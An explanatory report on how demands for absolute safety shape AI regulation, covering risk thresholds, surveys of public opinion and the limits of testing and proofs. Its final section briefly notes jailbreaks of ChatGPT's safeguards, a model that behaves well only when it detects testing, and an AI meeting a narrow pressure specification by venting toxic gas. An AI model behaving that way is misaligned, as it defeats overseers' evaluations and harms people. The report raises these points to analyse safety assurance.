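# How demands for absolute safety shape AI regulation

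## Absolute safety demands and the standards they compete with

An absolute safety demand is a call for a technology to be guaranteed safe, or to carry no risk, before anyone may build or release it. People have made such demands about food additives, air pollution and nuclear power, and now make them about artificial intelligence, especially frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Lawmakers who want to respond must turn the demand into wording that a regulator can apply, and their choice of wording matters a lot.

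Compare two sentences that a law could contain:

- No developer may release an AI model until it has proved that the model carries no risk of causing mass deaths.
- No developer may release an AI model if the chance that it will cause mass deaths in a given year exceeds one in a million.

Under the no-risk wording, a developer has to rule out every way its model could lead to a catastrophe, including misuse by strangers, failures in settings it never tested, and routes that nobody has thought of yet. Under the one-in-a-million wording, it has to estimate the risk, defend its method and keep the estimate under the limit. It may then release a model that it knows has a small chance of helping to kill a great many people. Writing that permission into a statute is uncomfortable, which is probably part of why the no-risk wording appeals.

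### The permit rule

Zero-risk and risk-tolerance standards both allow an activity if r ≤ t, where r is the estimated risk of a given harm and t is the highest risk the law tolerates. A zero-risk standard sets t = 0. A risk-tolerance standard sets t above zero, so it allows residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards are in place) up to that level.

Lowering the risk threshold t from one in a million to one in a billion makes the rule stricter, which means more testing, more safeguards and fewer permits. Lowering it to zero makes the size of any remaining risk irrelevant. A model with a one-in-ten chance of disaster and a model with a one-in-a-trillion chance both fail, and a developer that cuts its risk a thousandfold gains no legal benefit unless it eliminates the risk entirely. The developer and regulator then argue about whether any route to harm exists at all.

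In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) describe how the rule could work for AI with t above zero. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, which corresponds to t, and the range of conditions in which the system will run. Engineers then test the system on many randomly disturbed inputs and compute an upper bound on its true failure rate, without needing to see inside the model. The system passes if the bound is no higher than δ. Levy and Perl demonstrated the procedure on an automatic braking system. It covers errors that arise in the model itself but not deliberate attacks, which is a big omission for frontier AI, where misuse is much of the worry. Still, it usefully separates the authority's job from the engineers', because choosing δ is a value judgment that testing cannot settle. The procedure cannot be run with δ = 0, because an upper bound computed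 from a finite number of tests is above zero.

Most AI rules have a threshold for acceptable risk that nobody has written down. Levy and Perl found no number for it in the EU AI Act, in the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, or in the Council of Europe's AI treaty. American bills have the same gap. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks the draft SAFE AI Act as the strongest of three current proposals in Congress. Under that draft, the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. "Unacceptably" implies that some danger is acceptable, but the draft doesn't specify how much.

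Companies also leave their risk tolerance undefined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 4 percent for how its safety framework (its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them) set a risk tolerance. The company had promised to bring risk to an "acceptable" level without defining the word. The graders argued that the company will operate with some tolerance anyway, so it would do better to state it.

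### Alternatives to zero

The simplest alternative to absolute safety is a numerical limit on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples already in use. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A fleet flying ten million hours a year at that limit would average one such failure a century. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The AI equivalent is a risk threshold, a limit stated as the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* considers such thresholds more principled than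 limits on what a system can do, but harder to evaluate reliably.

A de minimis exception keeps a zero-risk standard in the legal text but lets regulators ignore very small risks, so the threshold they apply is slightly above zero. However, small risks add up. If a thousand AI products each carry a one-in-a-million chance of killing a particular person, a regulator may ignore every one of them, even though together they give that person about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being killed.

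Like a strict zero-risk rule, these approaches can ignore cost. The legal scholar Waisman (2016) describes a "safety-based" family of rules, under which regulators must eliminate a risk or reduce it to a specified level regardless of the cost to industry. Much of the criticism of zero-risk laws is therefore criticism of ignoring cost, and it applies equally to a limit of one in a billion if regulators set that limit without considering cost.

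Best feasible control considers cost indirectly and sets no risk threshold t. Waisman defines it as reducing a risk as far as regulators can without threatening the industry's existence or competitive stability. Driesen, in *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection*, defends the approach as the strictest regulation that avoids widespread plant shutdowns. Parts of the US Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the Occupational Safety and Health Act work this way. Under such a rule, an AI developer would have to adopt the strongest safeguards its industry could bear, and any remaining risk would be legal, even if it were large.

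Reasonable care is the duty to take the precautions a sensible party would take in the circumstances. It concerns the developer's conduct and does not set a maximum level of risk. A court typically applies it after something has gone wrong, asking whether the company tested for the problem and acted on the warnings it had. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI firms and give the government power to block unsafe models.

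Another standard is cost-benefit analysis, under which regulators reduce a risk until further reduction would cost more than it is worth. The Congressional Research Service's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Tradeoffs* (2011) recounts the best-known evidence for it. Tammy Tengs and John Graham studied 185 life-saving measures in the United States, which cost $21.4 billion a year and averted 56,700 premature deaths. They found no relationship between how cost-effective a measure was and whether anyone had implemented it. They calculated that spending the same money on only the most efficient measures would save about twice as many lives.

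Critics dispute the analysis. In practice, an official who declines to regulate an air pollutant also cannot send the savings to a vaccination program, because the money stays with the companies and their customers. For frontier AI, Ziosi and colleagues object that cost-benefit analysis works poorly under deep uncertainty and for harms that nobody can price.

### Four things people mean by zero

People debating "zero" in AI policy often conflate a long-term goal, a legal limit, a ban on a defined act, and a burden of proof on the developer. A person can support any one of these without supporting the other three.

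A person can hold zero harm as a goal and still accept some risk. In 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted the aim that nobody should die or suffer serious injury in road traffic, but driving stayed legal. Planners built roundabouts because they prevent fatal collisions, even though they cause more minor ones. Annual road deaths fell from 541 in 1997 to 221 in 2019. An engineer at an AI company can similarly want no one ever to build a weapon with the help of its models, and can judge each year's work by that aim. The same engineer may think it right to release a model at a small estimated risk, oppose any ban, and believe regulators should have to show that a model is too dangerous.

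A zero legal limit makes a risk threshold of zero (t = 0) legally binding. For example, a senator might want regulators to pull an AI toy off the shelves if they show that it carries any risk of encouraging a child to self-harm. This is not a ban on a defined act, because AI toys as such remain legal. Regulators bear the burden of proof. Zero is also not a long-term goal, because the senator plans to relax the limit in five years, when better tests exist.

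A prohibition doesn't require anyone to estimate r. The SAFE AI Act would let a testing center in the Commerce Department require human oversight of AI development and limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Someone who supports such a ban can accept that research with humans in charge is still dangerous, and that some of the banned projects would have been harmless. They can also favor a numerical tolerance for everything else and require the government to prove that a company violated the ban.

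The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is thin. The MONITOR Act, another of the three proposals, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A supporter of licensing could accept a one-in-a-million risk. But a developer that had run too few tests to show its model's risk was that low would be denied a license, even though no one had demanded zero risk.

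Real proposals mix these standards. The no-risk sentence at the start of this section combines a zero limit with a burden of proof. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, combines a prohibition with a burden of proof. Its signers want a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that would far outperform people at nearly everything) until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. "Safely" is a high bar, but it doesn't mean zero risk.

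Strong language about danger is a poor guide to whether a group demands absolute safety. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups warned of catastrophic and plausibly existential risks, but they asked for binding government standards and independent audits, which are compatible with almost any threshold for acceptable risk.

### What can happen to an absolute rule

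If a legislature enacts t = 0, the decisions made under the rule are a better guide to what became of it than the text is.

Regulators may enforce a zero-risk requirement as written. They are doing so if an agency rejects a model whose estimated risk everyone agrees is minute, cites the zero-risk wording as its reason, and wins in court.

The rule may instead prove unworkable, meaning that officials try to apply it but cannot reach decisions. Deadlines pass, applications pile up, and the agency issues few rulings of any kind. Developers stay out of the market, as they would if the agency promptly refused every application, but in that case the agency would be enforcing its rule.

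A symbolic rule remains in force and declares a goal but changes little conduct. Regulators issue no refusals or fines, and developers release the same models as in a neighboring country without the rule. The comparison with the neighboring country is necessary because a lack of refusals and fines could also mean that everyone obeyed the rule.

Finally, officials may abandon the rule. Amending or repealing it leaves dated documents, but reinterpretation is harder to spot because the wording stays the same. Signs of reinterpretation include guidance or a judgment in which "no risk" comes to mean "no significant risk," or approval of a product whose official risk estimate is above zero. De minimis exceptions can arise this way.

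An absolute rule can be enforced literally and later abandoned, so an assessment of one should state the period it covers. In the late 1980s, the US Customs Service ran a zero-tolerance program that banned illegal drugs on vessels outright rather than setting a risk limit. It impounded vessels carrying any amount, including two research ships with small quantities of marijuana, and then quietly dropped the program.

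### Why failures are hard to interpret

The best-known absolute rules are a poor guide to how often such rules end badly, because many of them are known as failures. The usual example is the Delaney clause, a zero-risk rule for food. The Cato Institute's *Health and Safety*, a chapter of advice to Congress from a libertarian think tank, opens with a call to eliminate goals of zero risk from environmental and occupational health statutes. A writer making that case has good reason to pick the worst examples and little reason to mention a strict rule that works smoothly.

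When writers discuss failed rules more often than others, readers can greatly overestimate how often absolute rules fail. Suppose legislatures have passed 30 absolute rules and 6 of them failed, and writers discuss 5 of the 6 failures but only 1 of the 24 others. A reader who knows only the discussed rules would see 5 failures out of 6, or 83 percent, when the true rate is 20 percent.

The remedy is a list of laws compiled without regard to how each one turned out. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Only Two Statutory Provisions Protecting Health, Safety, and the Environment* is a start. It sorts 31 provisions of US law by type of standard. Eleven are technology-based, which is close to best feasible control, and only two require cost-benefit analysis. Ten are "effects-based," including the Delaney clause as well as the Endangered Species Act and the Wilderness Act, which are seldom mentioned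 in arguments about zero risk. Two more are phased bans, on ozone-depleting substances and on the industrial chemicals called PCBs. The list is still far from an answer, because the Center compiled it to show how rarely Congress requires cost-benefit analysis, the effects-based group mixes zero limits with limits above zero, and the list doesn't record what became of each provision.

Even a fair sample would not show whether a law's wording caused its results. Legislators probably choose absolute wording when a hazard frightens people and scientists understand it poorly. Such hazards would be hard to regulate under any wording, so poor results may be due to the hazard rather than the wording. According to the Congressional Research Service, US safety statutes differ in their standards of acceptable risk partly because separate committees wrote them at different times. Two laws with different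 wording are therefore also likely to involve different hazards, agencies and decades, which makes the effect of the wording hard to isolate.

Edvardsson Björnberg, who studies road safety targets, argues that a goal also needs monitoring, clear communication between levels of government, and political commitment backed by money. Research advisers for Western Australia's Towards Zero strategy recommended lower speed limits, which they estimated would prevent 1,600 deaths and serious injuries over 12 years. The public objected, and the state's Road Safety Council did not lower the limits. It is hard to blame the word "zero" for that, since drivers would have objected to the same limits under a target of halving deaths.

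Comparisons are therefore most informative when the agency and the hazard stay the same and only the wording of the rule changes, as when a legislature replaces a zero-risk clause with a limit above zero and the same officials apply both.

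## Why people want risks eliminated, and how AI risk framing changes their views

A legislator who writes "no risk" into a bill may be giving voters what they seem to want. Some people place special value on eliminating a danger entirely. One form of this is zero-risk bias, the preference for removing one risk completely over a larger reduction in total risk. It is less clear how much this bias explains opinion about AI. People tell pollsters they want AI to be very safe, but most of their answers fit a strict limit on risk above zero at least as well as a limit of zero.

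### Zero-risk bias

Suppose an AI company sells a home robot whose faults kill about 2 people a year and a medical chatbot whose bad advice kills about 40. The company has one spare team of engineers, which could either fix the robot completely, saving 2 lives a year, or improve the chatbot, saving 10 lives a year but leaving 30 deaths. Someone with a strong zero-risk bias would fix the robot.

A zero-risk standard that covered only home robots would force the company to make the same choice, even if its engineers and the regulator knew that the chatbot was the bigger problem.

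Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, put a similar choice to groups with an interest in American waste policy. They mailed a questionnaire to legislators, judges, oil and chemical executives, economists, environmentalists and waste-policy experts, and more than 400 people replied. One question described two cities with leaking landfills. The leaks caused 8 cancers a year in a city of 2 million people and 4 a year in a city of 1 million, so residents of both cities faced the same risk. Respondents ranked three ways to spend a limited clean-up budget. Half of them saw these numbers:

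| Plan | Cancers left in the larger city | Cancers left in the smaller city | Cancers avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly clean both landfills | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Completely clean the smaller city's landfill | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Concentrate on the larger city's landfill | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Half of the respondents saw a version in which complete clean-up prevented the fewest cancers, so anyone trying to prevent as many as possible should have ranked it last. Of these respondents, 42 percent did not rank it last, including 11 percent who ranked it first. The other half saw a version in which complete clean-up also avoided 6 cancers, and 18 percent of them ranked it first.

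The 11 percent is a better guide than the 42 percent to how many people would accept an extra cancer case in exchange for a clean site. A respondent who ranked the plans at random would avoid putting complete clean-up last two times in three, so some of the 42 percent may have been careless or confused. A preference for fairness doesn't explain the choice the 11 percent made, because complete clean-up leaves the two cities further apart in risk than either alternative.

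Legislators, judges and environmentalists showed the bias most often, and economists and waste-policy experts showed it least. This would matter for lawmaking if the legislators who replied were typical, but only about 9 percent of those contacted returned the questionnaire, and some had a staff member fill it in. Baron and colleagues treat their conclusions about bias as tentative because they can't tell from a mailed questionnaire why people answered as they did, but they note that Viscusi and co-authors found evidence of the same bias in 1987.

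Another question in the survey suggests a different motive. One company had illegally dumped waste at a remote site where it could not harm anyone. A second company, since defunct, had left identical waste on the edge of a growing town, where it was dangerous. Cleaning either site would cost the same, but 51 percent of respondents preferred to make the first company clean up its own harmless site rather than the dangerous one. They apparently thought that a polluter should deal with its own mess. They weren't trying to eliminate a risk, since the site they chose posed none to people. Some demands that an AI company eliminate every harm from its products may have the same motive, and telling people that the money would save more lives elsewhere won't answer those demands.

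Eliminating a risk completely also has practical benefits. A town that has fully cleaned its landfill can stop testing its wells, and its residents no longer have to trust an official's estimate of how much poison is left. Respondents may have had such benefits in mind, although the question didn't mention them.

Baron and colleagues suggest that zero-risk bias gives a psychological basis for Superfund, the US program for cleaning up hazardous waste, which critics accused of wasting money on complete clean-ups. This is plausible, but their survey came a decade after Congress passed the law, so it can show that some people's preferences match the policy but not that they produced it. Most respondents also opposed several of Superfund's central liability rules, so public intuition evidently doesn't explain the whole law.

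### Fear and probability neglect

Zero-risk bias affects how people judge the elimination of a risk, and a related habit, probability neglect, affects how they judge any reduction short of that. People who neglect probability focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay little attention to how likely it is.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, describe an experiment by the psychologists Rottenstreich and Hsee that shows the effect clearly. Participants imagined that they faced some chance of a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock, and said how much they would pay to avoid it. Others did the same for a $20 penalty. The median answers were:

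| Bad outcome | Payment to avoid a 1% chance | Payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People paid 18 times as much to avoid a near-certain loss of money as to avoid an unlikely one. But they paid less than one and a half times as much to avoid a near-certain shock as to avoid an unlikely one, even though the near-certain shock was 99 times as likely.

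If people think about AI catastrophe the way these participants thought about the shock, it will be hard to win public support for a risk-tolerance standard. A regulator could tighten the limit from one in a thousand to one in a million and get little credit, because voters would still picture the catastrophe. Only eliminating the risk would feel like progress. Zeckhauser and Sunstein mention a thought experiment about Russian roulette in which most people would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, even though both changes cut the chance of death by one in six. If anything, the player facing four bullets should pay more, since money is worth less to someone who will probably die.

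Public fear can drive regulation without pushing the legal limit to zero. Near the end of the Clinton administration, US officials proposed cutting the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The Bush administration suspended the change, but after a public outcry it accepted the stricter limit, which still allowed some arsenic. Zeckhauser and Sunstein cite an estimate that the new limit would cost each household under a dollar a year in the largest water districts and $163 in some of the smallest, which suggests that the public paid little attention to cost.

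Zeckhauser and Sunstein argue more broadly that fear makes people and governments overreact to extremely unlikely dangers. Applying that argument to AI requires some evidence that an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely, but the forecasts behind the Australian survey discussed next range from 2 to 12 percent by 2100. At those levels, probability neglect could easily make people do too little. In the shock experiment, participants offered to pay only $3 more to avoid a near-certain shock than a very unlikely one. Zeckhauser and Sunstein acknowledge in a footnote that people who ignore probabilities will respond too weakly when the probability is high.

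### How safe Australians want AI to be

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey that asked 933 Australians about levels of risk, whereas most polls about AI ask whether people are worried. Ninety-four percent expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. About half would refuse a 1 percent risk of catastrophe even if AI solved climate change and extended lifespans by 20 years.

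These answers set a high standard, but none of them amounts to a demand for zero risk. Airline accidents kill about 150 people in a typical year, by Noetel's figures, and people still fly. Some of the 94 percent may well want AI to be safer than that, or perfectly safe, because the figure combines people who chose the aviation standard with those who wanted a stricter one. Others may have taken "as safe as flying" to mean "very safe," without any accident rate in mind.

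On the question about delay, four in five respondents said they would wait ten years to cut the risk from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. They valued a large reduction that stopped short of zero, which someone who cared only about eliminating the risk would not. They may still have wanted no risk at all, since a person who wants zero risk could also prefer 0.5 percent to 5. Waiting also required little sacrifice in the survey, because respondents didn't have to give up a job or a medical treatment to get the safer outcome.

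A person could refuse a 1 percent risk of catastrophe and still accept a one-in-a-million risk, so refusing the first is not a demand for absolute safety. The refusal is not obviously a bias, either. If the catastrophe killed a quarter of humanity, a 1 percent chance of it would mean about 20 million expected deaths, and many people who are comfortable with probabilities would refuse that risk.

Australians may be unusually worried about AI. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reports that 65 percent of respondents to a Lowy Institute poll said AI's risks outweigh its benefits, up from 52 percent in 2024. A Pew Research Center survey of more than 30 countries found Australians among the people most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. *Australians are concerned about AI risks* describes an earlier round of the survey that Noetel reports,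 in which about one in three respondents thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. When people who believe this ask for strict rules, they are responding to a risk they consider substantial.

### Testing the "4,000 times" figure

Noetel says experts consider AI at least 4,000 times riskier than the aviation standard Australians expect. Noetel opens the article by asking readers to imagine five Dreamliners (large passenger jets) crashing every day. The article gives two measures of aviation risk, about 150 deaths a year and a one-in-30-million chance of death per flight, so a reader could easily apply the 4,000 figure to the wrong one.

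The multiple of 4,000 seems to compare expected deaths per year. Multiplying 150 deaths a year by 4,000 gives 600,000, or about 1,640 a day. Divided among five planes, that is roughly 330 people each, about a full Dreamliner. If the multiple applied to the risk per flight, it would turn one in 30 million into one in 7,500, and nobody is suggesting that each use of a chatbot carries a one-in-7,500 chance of death.

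The figure can also be checked against the forecasts. At 600,000 a year, about 45 million people would die in the 75 years to 2100. The lowest forecast that Noetel cites is a 2 percent chance of catastrophe over that period. For a 2 percent chance to produce 45 million expected deaths, the catastrophe would have to kill about 2.25 billion people on average:

45 million ÷ 0.02 = 2.25 billion

That is a little over a quarter of humanity, a believable average for a mixture of extinction and lesser disasters. Noetel also says AI experts put the risk at 30,000 times that of aviation. If that multiple corresponds to the 12 percent forecast, the same calculation gives about 2.8 billion deaths, so the two claims are roughly consistent.

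The arithmetic seems sound, but the Dreamliner image is misleading. It describes a steady toll, as if 600,000 people were already dying every year, and Noetel calls this the level of risk that Australians "currently face." The forecast, however, gives a 98 percent chance that no such catastrophe happens by 2100 and a 2 percent chance that a huge number of people die. Spreading the expected deaths evenly over 75 years also assigns as much risk to this year as to 2060, which makes little sense if the danger comes mainly from systems that don't exist yet.

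A legislator who wanted to enact "aviation-level safety" would first have to choose a unit for measuring risk. If the law allowed AI to cause 150 expected deaths a year worldwide, the highest permitted chance of a catastrophe that would kill 2.25 billion people would be about one in 15 million per year. The 0.5 percent risk in the question about delay, spread over the years to 2100, is about one in 15,000 per year, which is a thousand times higher. Most respondents endorsed the aviation standard and most endorsed the delay, so many people must have backed both. Those answers are consistent, because preferring a 0.5 percent risk to a 5 percent risk doesn't mean accepting 0.5 percent. But a legislator can't get a risk threshold from the survey, because the numbers in its two most striking results are so far apart.

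### How framing changes concern

If fear makes people want risks eliminated, news coverage of human extinction from AI might push the public to demand absolute safety. Experiments so far have mostly tested the earlier question of whether such coverage changes people's beliefs about AI at all.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

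The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This is a modest shift, equivalent to one reader in four moving up by one point and the rest not moving. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, ratings rose by 0.31 points, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

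Critics often argue that warnings about existential risk from AI distract the public from harms it is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this. Headlines about existential risk raised how capable participants thought AI was of causing immediate harms by 0.18 points in the first experiment, and the effect was weaker in the third. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where the headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after correction and didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. With or without the headlines, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

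Stories about individuals seem to raise concern about AI more than statistics do. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the US, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI and rated their concern before and after. Every story increased concern, but stories about identifiable victims increased it significantly more than stories about numbers of victims. This is awkward for regulators defending a numerical risk limit, such as one in a million, because they have to talk about a fraction while campaigners for zero risk can talk about one dead teenager.

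Even if warnings about extinction raise concern, they do badly at getting people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. A typical respondent therefore saw each message three or four times, alongside different sets of other messages.

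Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. One poor message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did much to lower the average for mental health. Three messages are a small sample of any theme.

These results are compatible with those of Hoes and Gilardi. A warning about extinction can make readers somewhat more worried than no warning would, and still be less compelling than a message about their job. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group, so they measured the messages' relative appeal, not whether any of them changed people's minds. Several of the researchers also work for organizations that want to mobilize the public on AI, though their finding counts against the approach of the many campaigners who lead with extinction.

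Demands for zero risk from AI could therefore come from campaigns about ordinary harms sooner than from campaigns about extinction, because few politicians would want to argue that any number of children harmed by chatbots is tolerable. This is a guess, since participants in the message test did not choose between rules. If it is right, a bill that promises zero risk of human extinction would address a danger that moves relatively few voters to act, while pressure for zero risk would build around products such as AI companions for teenagers.

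### What people prefer when they compare rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to testing opinions about the rules themselves. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Their conjoint experiment showed respondents pairs of made-up proposals whose features varied at random, so that the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. The proposals, which covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, differed in whether they prioritized safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether regulation was national or international.

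Proposals that prioritized safety won 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritized innovation, about four times the gap for either of the other features. Since every contest has one winner and one loser, safety-first proposals won roughly 56 percent of the time and innovation-first proposals roughly 44 percent. Some contests must have paired two proposals with the same priority. If half did, as simple random assignment would produce, safety-first proposals won about 62 percent of their contests against innovation-first ones.

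These respondents leaned toward the safety-first proposal but didn't treat safety as an absolute requirement. They often gave it up for another feature they liked, or because they preferred innovation. The lean toward safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, and more modest in India. In China it was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally leaned further toward safety.

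How much someone fears AI does little to predict which kind of rule they want. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a nationally representative US survey from 2023, separating soft measures, such as slowing AI development, from strong ones, such as banning advanced systems. People who perceived more risk were more likely to support both, as were people with more trust in government. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support restrictions. The analysis is correlational, so it can't show that fear or trust caused these views, but it suggests that a frightened public would accept rules of quite different strictness.

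Distrust may explain some absolute demands better than any bias about numbers. Only 23 percent of the Australians in Noetel's survey trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. In a separate survey of about 10,000 people in the US and four European countries, Trippenbach and colleagues found that 42 percent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent thought they did. A risk-tolerance standard requires people to trust someone's estimate of the risk. If voters think a company will understate its own estimate, they can reasonably demand no risk at all instead of negotiating over an acceptable level.

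Requiring zero risk doesn't solve that problem, because someone still has to certify that the risk is gone. Having someone other than the company estimate the risk comes closer. Noetel proposes mandatory safety testing, independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and about nine in ten respondents said such safeguards would increase their trust.

### When a poll offers "until proven safe"

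Poll questions can hide the difference between strict and absolute demands for safety. A pollster might ask when companies should be allowed to build superintelligence and offer three answers: as soon as possible, never, and not until someone proves it safe. A respondent who wants a mathematical guarantee will choose the last answer, but so will one who would accept a one-in-a-million risk after independent tests, because the only alternatives are recklessness and a permanent ban. Someone who favors a ban for now but dislikes the word "never" may choose it too.

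A campaign could truthfully tell a legislator that most people want proof of safety before anyone builds superintelligence, but not how much proof they want or how much risk they would tolerate, because the poll answer requires proof without stating a threshold. Pollsters could fix much of this by also asking whether a risk of one in a thousand, one in a million or one in a billion would be low enough, with "no level above zero" as another choice.

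The wording may soon have practical consequences. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the median expert and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record in forecasting contests) both saw a 50 percent chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Officials who impose such a restriction will have to give a more specific condition for lifting it than "when it is safe."

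None of the experiments above compares a guarantee of safety with a stated small risk. Hoes and Gilardi varied the danger that people read about, Trippenbach and colleagues varied the theme of the message, and Lundgren and Tallberg set safety against innovation. A legislator can learn from these experiments that support for regulation is broad and that concern rises with certain kinds of coverage, but not whether a bill would lose votes if its sponsor replaced "no risk" with "less than one in a million."

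A simple experiment could test how the wording of a safety requirement affects support for an AI law. Researchers could describe the same AI licensing law to everyone and randomly vary one sentence, so that some respondents read that a model must be guaranteed safe and others read that its chance of causing mass deaths must be below one in a million a year. If support were near 50 percent, they would need about 1,600 people per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference. A third group could read the guarantee version after learning that no set of tests can rule out every failure, to show how many people still want a guarantee when they have reason to doubt that anyone can give one.

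## Whether a developer can show that an AI system carries no risk

Testing can show that an AI system rarely fails, but it can't show that the system never will, because the next test might fail. Only a mathematical proof could plausibly show zero risk, because it can cover every case at once. But the proof covers only the cases in a mathematical description of the world, which may be wrong.

### What a clean test record shows

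Suppose an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) completes n tasks without failing. If its true failure rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

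p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a developer whose system completes 3,000 tests without a failure can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. More clean tests lower this bound, but no finite number brings it to zero.

In 2013, US roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A company would need its self-driving cars to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would take more than ten years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

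People often read more into a clean record than it supports. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues write in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. That is true, but a car that averaged one failure per million miles would have a 37 percent chance of covering that distance without a failure.

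To show that it fails no more than once in a million tasks, an AI agent would need to complete 3 million tasks in a row without a failure. If each task took an hour, a thousand copies could finish in about four months. Checking the results might be harder. At five minutes per task, checking would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work for one person. An agent that only just met the limit would still fail about ten times a day if customers gave it ten million tasks a day.

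Even these numbers are too optimistic for general-purpose AI. The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, that conditions of use stay stable, and that the system behaves the same in use as in tests, and all three assumptions can fail.

A developer might produce its 3 million tasks by changing the names and dates in 1,000 templates. If the agent handles every version of a template the same way, the tasks count as only 1,000 trials, and the bound is three in 1,000.

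Conditions change too. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, so an early safety record might not last. Attackers are a bigger problem, because they look for whatever the testers missed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

The third assumption fails if a model can tell when it is being tested and behaves well only then. In that case, passing more tests adds no evidence that the model is safe in use. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares assessing modern AI to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

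### How a proof of safety would work

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of safety-critical AI, such as a system that controls the valves in a chemical plant, to offer mathematical guarantees through a three-part approach.

1. Engineers write a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. Here it would include equations for how the pressure in a tank responds to each valve, with ranges for anything the engineers can't measure exactly.
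2. They write a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes. It might require the pressure to stay below 10 bar, or the chance of exceeding 10 bar in a year to stay below one in a million.
3. A verifier, which is a piece of software, checks whether the AI's actions meet the specification in every situation that the world model allows. If they do, it produces a proof that outsiders can check. If it finds no proof, a simpler backup controller can run the plant.

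Unlike testing, the proof would cover situations that nobody has tried. But it would apply only to the tank as the equations describe it. If the engineers assumed that valves always open on command and one rusts shut, the real tank could burst even though the proof contains no mistake. Because the specification mentions only pressure, the AI could also satisfy it by venting toxic gas over a town.

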